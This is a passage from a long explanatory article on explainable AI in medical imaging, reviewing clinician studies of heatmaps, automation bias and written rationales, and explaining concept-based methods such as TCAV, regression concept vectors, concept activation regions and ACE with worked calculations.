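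For one patient, the top factor in one of the two lists was the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm, while the other list did not contain that sign. At most one list could have ranked the right factors first, yet the clinicians were largely unconcerned as long as the warning was accurate. Six of them indicated that they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said, "even if the explanation's not that great, it's up to us". The clinicians would go to the patient after a warning anyway and look for the cause there.

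Of the fourteen clinicians, ten wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate over several hours, rather than facts like the length of stay. Nine wanted the patient's history taken into account, and seven wanted explanations that were short and optional. Some thought junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first and matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool. That conclusion rests on what the clinicians expected, since none of them had used an AI-driven tool of this kind.

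Twelve participants said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. This preference for plausible explanations is risky when the doctor and the network make the same mistake. The interviews can't show how large the risk is because every warning in the scenarios was correct.

Dutch clinicians expressed similar wishes. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also built up a practical sense of when systems work by trying them out, which requires no explanation method.

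Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked about explanations that clinicians had just used. They showed 39 nurses and physicians in the United States five patient cases that a network had classed as high-risk, each with three types of explanation:

- An attribution scored how much each measurement had contributed to the prediction, much as a heatmap does for the regions of an image.
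- A counterfactual listed changes to the measurements that would have moved the patient out of the high-risk group.
- A rule gave conditions, such as a heart rate above 92, that were enough for the prediction to stay high whatever the other values were.

The clinicians rated all three types favourably, and attributions had the most positive effects on trust, understanding and which measurements the clinicians considered important. Nearly half preferred to see several types together. However, the researchers chose the five cases from the top 5% of predicted risk, altered them to raise the risk further and had a physician confirm that they looked high-risk. No participant saw a wrong prediction, so more trust was always appropriate. The study also used patient records, and clinicians may value other types of explanation for images.

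The interviews therefore support only some of the promises. Clinicians want help judging the patient in front of them. Six of the fourteen in the Australian group wanted to know how certain a prediction is and whether it could be biased, which was the closest the group came to wanting to audit a network.

Accountability is different because institutions also have a stake in it. Borra and colleagues observe that a doctor who does not understand a recommendation cannot justify it to others. They add that the US Food and Drug Administration's action plan for AI in medical devices and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation emphasise transparency, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, and that developers who fall short may have trouble getting approval. In the Dutch interviews, by contrast, clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, and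 reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a system's uncertainty or errors. A heatmap in the patient's file would document that the hospital had an explanation, but on its own it would neither show that the doctor had good reason to follow the network nor help a doctor who later has to answer for a mistake.

### Fifty-one studies of clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) of studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. The researchers searched five databases up to November 2025, found 5,687 unique records and kept 51 studies. They excluded 90 papers at the last stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

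Of the 51 studies, 37 used attribution methods, which score how important each part of the input is and usually show the scores as a heatmap. Twenty used Grad-CAM. Eleven studies used examples, such as similar past cases, and only six used concepts. The median number of participants was 10.

The review then sorts the studies by whether explanations had a positive effect. The table includes only studies that measured an outcome directly, for instance with a rating scale or a count of correct diagnoses.

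| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in the clinic | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means protection against accepting the network's errors. It is the outcome closest to the promise that experts will reject wrong predictions, but researchers have measured it the least and found the worst results for it. None of the outcomes covers whether clinicians can detect a shortcut, repair a network, or diagnose better on their own after using one. The review also found no study that followed clinicians over time, and almost none that measured whether patients benefited.

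The positive results for understanding and trust come largely from questionnaires, which can mislead. One study in the review tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of explanation and found that they often understood less than they believed. Trust is also desirable only in proportion to the network's accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues count higher trust as a positive effect, but the doctor in the calculation above also trusted the network more and did worse at the second hospital as a result.

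The 23 positive results for decisions probably overstate what explanations contribute, because the review also accepted comparisons with doctors who had no AI. In one of its positive examples, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but almost all of that gain came from the network's prediction.

The review's counts are approximate. It rates 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk, which adds up to 52 instead of 51. Its numbers for study designs (20, 15, 14 and 3) also add up to 52, so the researchers may have counted one study twice. They also say that 21 studies surveyed perceptions without measuring any change in diagnostic behaviour, which leaves 30, fewer than the 34 credited with measuring decisions. These discrepancies would not reverse the general picture, but differences of one or two studies mean little.

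The largest study in the review, by Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), showed explanations of chest X-ray classifications to 118 people who were not medical experts. The review still counts them among its 861 clinicians and rates the study as its most rigorous. Without them, 743 participants remain in 50 studies, about 15 per study. The non-experts strongly preferred altered images to heatmaps, but this may be weak evidence of what radiologists would prefer.

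A count of positive results also gives a study of four radiologists the same weight as a survey of 97 clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues could not pool the results statistically because the studies differed too much in tasks and measurements. The few larger experiments are more informative than such counts.

### When researchers add a heatmap to a prediction

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) ran the trial that best separates the effect of a heatmap from that of the prediction. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours on 25 brain scans. They judged each scan first alone, then with the network's prediction, and finally with a heatmap made with SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over several noisy copies of an image. Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added.

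If every surgeon assessed every scan, there were 875 judgements in each condition. About 45 more of them were correct with the prediction, and about 7 more with the heatmap. The gain from the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance. Surgeons also always saw the heatmap last, so even a small real gain might come from looking at the same scan again.

In the study, 31% of the changes surgeons made in response to the heatmap were wrong. At about that rate, ten changed diagnoses would remove seven errors and introduce three new ones, for a net gain of four correct diagnoses. The average gain therefore doesn't show that some patients would have been better off if the surgeon had never seen the heatmap.

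A breast-cancer study by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) had a worse result. The review reports that 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the suspected tumour and then a more elaborate map with confidence values. Diagnostic accuracy was lower with the detailed explanations than with the simplest form of AI support, so extra information can evidently distract doctors even when it is relevant. Clinicians also found the detailed versions harder to understand and did not trust the system more.

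Natali, Famiglini and colleagues (2023) gave 16 orthopaedists coloured heatmaps along with a network's predictions and found no improvement in accuracy. In prostate imaging, Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024) found that ten radiologists rated all the heatmap methods poorly, mainly because the maps marked lesions in the wrong place.

Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) added a network's assessment of chest X-rays, with Grad-CAM heatmaps, to the routine emergency department care of patients with suspected COVID-19 pneumonia. The network was accurate, but according to the review, the 45 participating physicians did not change their diagnoses. This is the most realistic of these tests but a less precise one. Physicians saw the prediction and the heatmap together, so the result doesn't isolate the heatmap's effect. They may also have had little reason to change their diagnoses because they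 already agreed with the network in most cases.

Some results favour heatmaps. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported clearly better grading of narrowed neck arteries when doctors at three centres used an explainable network in real time, although the review doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2023) found better performance among radiologists assessing suspicious breast findings, but only four took part. Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) compared heatmap designs and found that 16 readers were more accurate with finer-grained maps in conventional colours. Because design affects accuracy, a poor result for one heatmap doesn't show that all heatmaps perform poorly.

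The weak results are somewhat surprising because, as Thijssen and colleagues found for polyps, a heatmap that misses the lesion can be a sign of a wrong diagnosis. But doctors see one heatmap at a time, and a network can use the right region and still misclassify it. The heatmap of a misclassified tumour may therefore lie on the tumour, which gives the doctor a reason to trust the error.

### Automation bias and its opposite

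Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect against automation bias. The breast-cancer study is one of the two with negative results. In the other, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) found that ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, whatever type of explanation they received. Ud Din and colleagues apply this figure to deliberately misclassified cases in one passage and to the AI's predictions in general in another. The figure would be alarming if it covered only wrong predictions, but following 86% of all predictions could be sensible if the network were right about that often.

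The orthopaedists showed no effect. The mixed result came from Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024). Their six clinicians became more confident in both right and wrong predictions when they saw typical examples and scores for visual attributes. Such explanations are closer to concepts than to heatmaps, so the problem is not limited to heatmaps.

Both positive results came from designs that made doctors compare alternatives. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) showed 16 readers similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and their sense of when to trust the system. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that doctors who have to weigh alternatives think harder than doctors who look at a highlighted region. This explanation is reasonable, but the studies were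 small and the same researcher led both.

Two studies outside the review's main collection support its pessimistic conclusion about heatmaps. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists who examined mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical scores, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The review excluded this study because the researchers made the explanations by hand, but that is arguably an advantage here, since badly computed heatmaps cannot account for the failure. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, which makes the explanations unlikely to expose errors.

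Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant assessed every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting incorrect advice. With annotations, participants rejected correct advice less often and performed better, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

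*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version of the trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers. When the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time. Because this result compares correct annotated advice with no AI, it does not separate the benefit of the annotations from the benefit of being given the right answer. The trial found no clear time saving for readers.

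The advice was correct in 80% of cases, or 40 of the 50 scans if the proportion held exactly, so readers had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A reader who rejects 15% of the correct advice gets 6 scans wrong, while one who accepts half of the incorrect advice gets only 5 wrong. The finding that under-reliance does more harm therefore depends partly on the network's accuracy. With a less accurate network, over-reliance could do more harm.

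The annotations may also differ from a typical heatmap by marking the suspected bleeding itself, which a radiologist can check directly on the scan. A heatmap shows which parts of the image affected the network's score, and these need not be where the bleeding is. This difference could explain why annotations helped here when heatmaps so often failed elsewhere, though the trial did not compare the two.

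Experience with the task seems to determine who benefits from explanations. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares clinicians with lay people. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), reports 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people as participants. The lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and the physicians listed possible diagnoses for skin diseases. Some participants saw only the network's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heatmap or a written explanation from a large language model.

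HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that every type of explanation made the lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the network. The persuasive heatmap in the calculation above follows the same pattern. The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The results for physicians support his warning about beginners more clearly than his claim that explanations can help experts.

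The study also gives a reason to keep trying. The network did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when an image contained unusual features or irrelevant objects. A doctor who could tell these situations apart would therefore outperform both. Participants relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own opinion, so the researchers suggest that an interface should ask for the doctor's diagnosis first. This precaution would work with any type of explanation, or with none.

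### Written rationales

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can explain a diagnosis in sentences. Unlike a heatmap, the text can name the property that supposedly mattered, such as an irregular border or uneven colour. Doctors also explain their reasoning to each other this way.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that marks regions of a skin image and explains them in words. Compared with a system that gave no explanations, it increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports better diagnoses too. These results are evidence that explanations can help specialists, and they fit the idea that explanations in a doctor's own vocabulary work better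 than heatmaps.

In the dermatology experiment with lay people, written explanations were especially persuasive and raised confidence even when the network was wrong, according to HospiMedica. People often found vague or generic rationales more convincing than specific ones. They can check a specific claim, such as "the left border is irregular", against the image and may find it false, but a sentence that would suit almost any mole gives them nothing to check.

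The format of the text also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists received written support from a language model in different formats. They performed best with step-by-step reasoning, which also helped them follow the advice more selectively. Lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, even though radiologists use such lists in their own work. Perhaps readers have several chances to notice a mistake in a chain of steps, whereas a wrong answer seems more credible when it is listed with reasonable alternatives.

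These experiments measure how a rationale affects readers but don't test whether it is faithful. Faithfulness depends partly on how the system produces the text. If one network classifies the image and a separate language model then writes a justification from the image and the label, the language model has no access to the classifier's calculations. Its text can describe features that a dermatologist would consider relevant, whether or not the classifier used them. If the classifier had relied on a ruler next to the mole, the text might still mention an irregular border.

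If one model produces both the diagnosis and the rationale, the rationale could reflect the model's calculation more closely, particularly when the model writes its reasoning first and bases the diagnosis on it. Even then, the rationale is another output of the model, not a record of its internal steps. The ruler may have determined the diagnosis before the model wrote anything about the border.

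A developer can test a rationale by changing the image. If the text gives the irregular border as the reason, the developer can smooth only the border. If the diagnosis stays the same, that counts against the rationale, unless other features were enough to support the diagnosis. The developer can then restore the border and erase the ruler. If the diagnosis changes and the text never mentioned the ruler, the rationale left out something the model used.

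## How can an expert test a network for a named concept?

A developer can erase a ruler from a photograph of a mole, but "irregular blood vessels" are hard to erase from an endoscopy image without changing anything else. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), developed by Kim and colleagues, avoids this problem by working on the network's activations instead of the image. The network doesn't need retraining, and the expert can choose the concept after training.

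### From example images to a direction

The expert starts by collecting images that show the concept and comparison images that don't, usually random ones. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than other concepts for the label "dumbbell". This agreed with earlier work in which a picture of a dumbbell generated by a network included an arm holding it.

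Someone then has to choose a layer. A program passes every image through the network and records the activations at that layer. If the layer has 1,280 channels at 8 × 8 positions, this produces 81,920 numbers per image.

Next, the program fits a linear classifier to these lists. The classifier multiplies each entry of the activation **a** by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and assigns the image to the concept if the result is positive. The activations for which the result is exactly zero form a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept examples and scaled to length 1:

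$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad \text{where } w\cdot a + b > 0 \text{ on the concept's side}$$

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the boundary for "polyp" is the line 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 10. A polyp image with activation (2, 3) gives 18 and lies on the concept's side, while an ordinary image with activation (1, 0) gives 3 and lies on the other. Dividing the weights (3, 4) by their length, 5, gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

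The classifier's accuracy on new examples helps an expert choose a layer. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to detect throughout a network, whereas objects and people were easier to detect in later layers. An expert can also sort other images by how closely their activations line up with the CAV. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because the example photographs showed men in suits. An endoscopist who sorted images by "polyp" and found insertion tubes at the top would know to replace the examples. High accuracy alone is not enough. According to *Navigating Neural Space*, signals unrelated to the concept can turn a CAV away from the concept's true direction even when it separates the examples well.

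### From a direction to a score

The program now takes images of the class under study and calculates how the class score would change if each activation moved slightly along the CAV. Let f be the part of the network up to the chosen layer and h the part that turns the activation into the score for class k. The change per unit of movement is the directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h_k(f(x)+\epsilon v_C)-h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v_C$$

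The last expression multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adds the products. With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), five images labelled "abnormal" might give these results:

| Image | Gradient of the "abnormal" score | Calculation | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.60 + 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.30 + 0.24 | −0.06 |
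| 4 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.24 + 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 5 | (−0.1, 0.5) | −0.06 + 0.40 | 0.34 |

If Xₖ stands for the images of class k, the formula for the TCAV score is:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.8. Images 1 and 2 count equally, although the same small move raises image 2's class score only one twenty-fifth as much as image 1's. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the sizes of the derivatives, but the share of positive derivatives is easier to read and compare.

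### Could the score be an accident?

Two sets of random images also produce a CAV. With 60 images and 81,920 numbers per image, some flat boundary will almost always separate any 30 of them from the other 30, so finding a boundary proves nothing about the concept.

Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with different random comparison images, and calculate a TCAV score for each run. If the concept is meaningful, the scores should be consistent. A t-test checks whether their mean differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain:

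$$t = \frac{\overline{\text{TCAV}} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their scores. The researchers also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when someone tests several hypotheses. The test correctly removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer.

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) points out that the published software compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random images instead of with the fixed value 0.5. This can change whether the result is significant. Suppose 500 runs give a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Against the fixed value, t is about 3.4, which is significant. Against 500 random CAVs with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, t is only about 1.2, which is not. In either case, a mean of 0.53 would be of little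 interest to a doctor.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The captions were more reliable in some training sets than in others. The researchers then measured how much each network depended on the captions by testing its accuracy on pictures without them. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cucumbers, as the captions became less reliable, both the TCAV score for the picture itself and the accuracy without captions rose. Fifty online workers who looked at heatmaps for two of the networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers did not give TCAV scores to a similar group, so the experiment shows that the scores were accurate but not that people would have used them better than heatmaps.

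### Related concepts and the retinopathy case

Some concepts overlap so much that their CAVs point in similar directions. Polyps and inflamed tissue may both be redder than the surrounding tissue, so CAVs trained against random images could both point partly towards "red". A relative CAV removes much of what the concepts share. The program trains the classifier to separate images of concept C from images of concept D, rather than from random images, and the resulting vector points from D towards C. With three or more concepts, the program can compare each one with examples of all the others. Kim and colleagues compared striped, dotted and meshed textures this way.

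A score near 0.5 could then mean that both concepts matter equally or that neither matters, and a concept's score can fall just because the expert compares it with a more important one.

The original medical test used relative CAVs on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors assign these grades by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for a sign irrelevant to the grade.

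For grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should. But HMA, another type of aneurysm, also scored fairly high, although it is typical of grade 2. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who advised the researchers said she would like it to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

The scores led the doctor to a specific suspicion, but they don't fully explain the error. A high score for grade 1 means a small move towards HMA raises the output for grade 1, which by itself would make the network choose that grade more often. The network would over-grade only if the same move raised the output for grade 2 even more, and a TCAV score does not compare the two increases. Kim and colleagues consulted one doctor and did not carry out her correction.

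### Concepts that come in degrees

A microaneurysm is either present or absent, but the nucleus of a cell always has some size. A pathologist could sort images into "large nuclei" and "small nuclei", but the cut-off would be arbitrary and the sorting would discard most of the measurement. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a regression. For each example image j, the expert supplies a measurement c, such as the average area of the nuclei, and the program finds the vector that best predicts the measurements from the activations:

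$$\min_{v}\sum_{j}\big(c_j - v\cdot f(x_j)\big)^2$$

This regression concept vector points towards activations of images with larger nuclei. The program computes directional derivatives along it as before, but Graziani and colleagues summarise them with a different score:

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression captures, and μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives. The five derivatives in the table above have a mean of 0.344 and a standard deviation of 0.371, so with an R² of 0.5, Br would be about 0.46. A negative Br means that an increase in the measurement lowers the output. The researchers then divide every concept's score by the largest absolute score, so that all scores fall between −1 and 1.

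Researchers tested a network that distinguishes tumour from normal tissue in lymph node samples from breast cancer patients. They measured the concepts in 300 images of breast tissue with the nuclei already outlined. Contrast within the nuclei pushed the output towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. This fits the grading system pathologists use, in which unusually dark nuclei are a sign of abnormality. Texture correlation, which measures how similar neighbouring pixels are, pushed the output towards "normal" more strongly, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. Nucleus area also had a significant effect. The regression could not reliably find a direction for the Euler coefficient, which depends on the number of holes in a shape, so its Br was close to zero. The TCAV test did not rule this concept out.

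Graziani and colleagues wanted to use the size of the derivatives, which TCAV discards. But dividing by their standard deviation cancels their scale, so Br would stay the same if every derivative were ten times smaller. Br is large mainly for concepts that the regression captures well and that affect the network's output similarly across images.

### Concepts that no straight boundary separates

A CAV exists only if a flat boundary can at least roughly separate the concept from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that a network need not arrange concepts this way, since training only requires it to separate the classes. Their example is the concept "stripes" in a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows.

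Suppose a layer with two neurons places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one species from the other three, but no line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. A linear classifier computes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b for each animal. Its results for the tiger and the zebra add up to 2b, as do its results for the lion and the cow, so they can't be positive for both striped animals and negative for both plain ones.

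Crabbé and van der Schaar use a classifier that can draw curved boundaries and enclose several separate clusters. It relies on a kernel κ, a function that is large when two activations are close together. For an activation h, one can average its closeness to the N concept examples and subtract its average closeness to the N comparison examples:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h,h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h,h_n^{-})$$

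A positive value means that concept examples predominate nearby. In practice, a support vector classifier draws the boundary from a subset of the examples, which is faster. The activations on the concept's side of the boundary form the concept activation region. A region has no single direction along which to compute a derivative, so the new score, TCAR, is the share of the class's images whose activations lie inside the region.

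The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, and compared the scores with how often each concept occurs in each class according to human labels. TCAR scores had a correlation with these frequencies of 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores. For example, TCAV linked yellow wings to the American crow, which is black.

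This comparison favours TCAR because it tests whether a score reflects the presence of a concept, not its effect on the output. Suppose 30% of an endoscopy network's "normal" images contain an insertion tube and the layer represents tubes well. The TCAR score for tubes would be about 0.3 whether or not the network used them to choose the label. An expert looking for shortcuts needs to know whether the concept affects the output, so TCAR cannot replace the directional derivative, but it can show that the network represents a concept that a CAV would miss.

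Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict whether they would die of it. The records did not include the five grades that doctors use to estimate how likely the cancer is to spread, but they did include the two scores from which doctors calculate the grade. This makes it less surprising that the classifier recognised the grades from the network's activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. The researchers used a flat boundary, so the example doesn't show the advantage of a curved one.

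### From slope to contribution

A directional derivative describes the effect of a small change from the current activation. Schrouff and colleagues note that a steep slope could accompany a rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92. They showed the problem in a network that classified bars as vertical or horizontal with 100% accuracy on test images. The bars were also red or green, but colour was unrelated to the label. Colour still had a significant TCAV score in two of the network's three layers.

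The last step of a typical network helps to explain such results. It computes the class score as a weighted sum of the activations, so the score's gradient is the same for every image. The directional derivative is therefore also the same for every image, and unless it is zero, the TCAV score is exactly 0 or 1, however small the effect.

The remedy of Schrouff and colleagues borrows from Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input, called the baseline, to the real one. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) follows a path between two activations, from the baseline a′ to the image's own activation a:

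$$\text{ICS}_{C,k} = \big((a-a')\cdot v_C\big)\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\cdot v_C \, d\alpha$$

The first factor is the distance between the two activations in the direction of the concept, and the integral is the average slope in that direction along the path. If the baseline is the same activation moved back along the CAV, the formula reduces to the difference between two outputs:

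$$\text{ICS}_{C,k} = h_k(a) - h_k(a')$$

Suppose the probability of "abnormal" is 0.90 for a patient's image and 0.35 after the program moves the activation away from "polyp". The ICS is the difference, 0.55, which is a local explanation for that patient. Averaging the ICS over all abnormal images gives a global explanation in the same units, so a doctor can see whether this patient's image is typical. For the coloured bars, the ICS was close to zero for colour and about 50 percentage points, up or down, for orientation.

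In a network that recognises pictures of basketball, TCAV gave scores of 0.91 for skin colour and 0.85 for gender. With ICS, neither concept's score was distinguishable from chance, and the ball had the largest effect. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this result does not prove the network is unbiased.

The user must choose a baseline, such as the activation of a black or white image, and the choice affects the result. Every ICS value is small if the program moves the activation only slightly away from the concept, and every direction appears to matter if it moves the activation very far. ICS also works poorly when a layer has many more entries than there are examples. When the researchers cut the number of examples per entry from 30 to 0.1, the measured difference between relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45% to 15%. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the images recovered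 some of the loss in other networks.

Schrouff and colleagues also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time, those with only global explanations 65%, and those with both local and global explanations 82%. The task concerned individual images, many of them unusual, so global explanations were unlikely to help much. Local ICS values may also give away part of the answer, since they measure changes in the probability that participants were trying to guess. The study doesn't establish how much either kind of explanation would help a doctor.

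### What the expert has to supply

Most of the expert's work is choosing concepts and finding examples. In *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification*, Amara, Samuel and König-Ries (2024) tried to reduce this work for a network that recognises tomato diseases. They built an ontology, a structured list of diseases and their visible symptoms, and used a program to make concept images from it. The images represented colours as plain patches in different shades, textures as grey patches cut from leaves, and shapes as leaf outlines.

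For mosaic virus, "yellow" had a TCAV score of 0.97 and "mosaic patches" 0.90, as a plant pathologist would expect. None of the expected symptoms contributed significantly to the label for spider mite damage, although 87% of the network's predictions of this class were correct. Amara and colleagues suspect that the network relies on a bias in the dataset. The artificial examples could also explain this result, because a plain yellow patch differs from a photograph of a healthy leaf in much more than colour.

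| Method | Material for each concept | Repetitions in the study |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, Kim and colleagues | As few as 30 example images, plus random images | Typically 500 training runs |
| TCAV, Amara and colleagues | 30 generated images, plus images of healthy leaves | 70 random CAVs for comparison |
| Regression concept vectors, Graziani and colleagues | One measurement for each of 300 images with outlined nuclei | 30 |
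| Concept activation regions, Crabbé and van der Schaar | 200 examples with the concept and 200 without | 10 for digits and heartbeats |
| TCAV with Integrated Gradients, Schrouff and colleagues | Examples as for TCAV, plus a baseline | 100 resampled datasets, each with 10 shuffled versions |

The methods also need images of the class under study, which a hospital that trained its own network already has. Suppose an endoscopist wants to test six concepts and takes half a minute to find and check each image. Collecting 30 images per concept would take an hour and a half, but collecting 200 with each concept and 200 without it would take 20 hours. Outlining nuclei by hand would take far longer, but is unnecessary if a suitable collection already exists.

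Testing six concepts in three layers with 500 runs each requires fitting 9,000 classifiers. This computing is still easier to provide than the expert's work, because each classifier is small and the program can compute an image's activations and gradients once and reuse them in every run.

In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) reviewed about 409 brain-imaging studies that used explanation methods and found none that used concepts. They suggest the need to supply sets of examples as a possible reason that medical imaging researchers have rarely used concept explanations.

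## How are the concepts a network has learned found and shown?

TCAV tests only the concepts its user chooses, so an endoscopist who tests "polyp" and "instrument" learns nothing about a cue she hasn't thought of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argue that the possible concepts are endless and that people's expectations determine which ones they try. When the researchers searched a network for concepts automatically, the most important one for the label "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They then checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

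In discovery methods, a program looks for patterns that recur in the activations, calculates how much each pattern affects the output and displays typical examples. A person names the patterns afterwards. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, identifies clustering and matrix factorisation as the two prominent ways to find such patterns. Other methods examine single channels or train a second network to split the activations into components.

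### Clustering image segments

Ghorbani's method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), starts with about 50 images of one class. A program cuts each image into 15, 50 and then 80 segments, so that small segments can capture a texture and large ones a whole object. It resizes each of the roughly 7,250 segments to the network's input size, fills the space around it with a uniform colour and records the network's activations at a chosen layer. K-means clustering then groups segments with similar activations. The program discards segments that fit their group poorly and computes a TCAV score for each group.

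ACE assumes that examples of a concept lie close together in the layer's activations and that each segment shows only one concept, so a segment that shows both a polyp and a reflection of the lamp must go into one group or the other. The expert sees a few segments from each group, next to the images they came from, with the highest-scoring groups first.

The program also discards patterns that occur in very few images, such as a patch of grass in a single photograph of a police van. This makes the groups tidier, but a doctor may need to know about a sign that appears in one patient out of 50.

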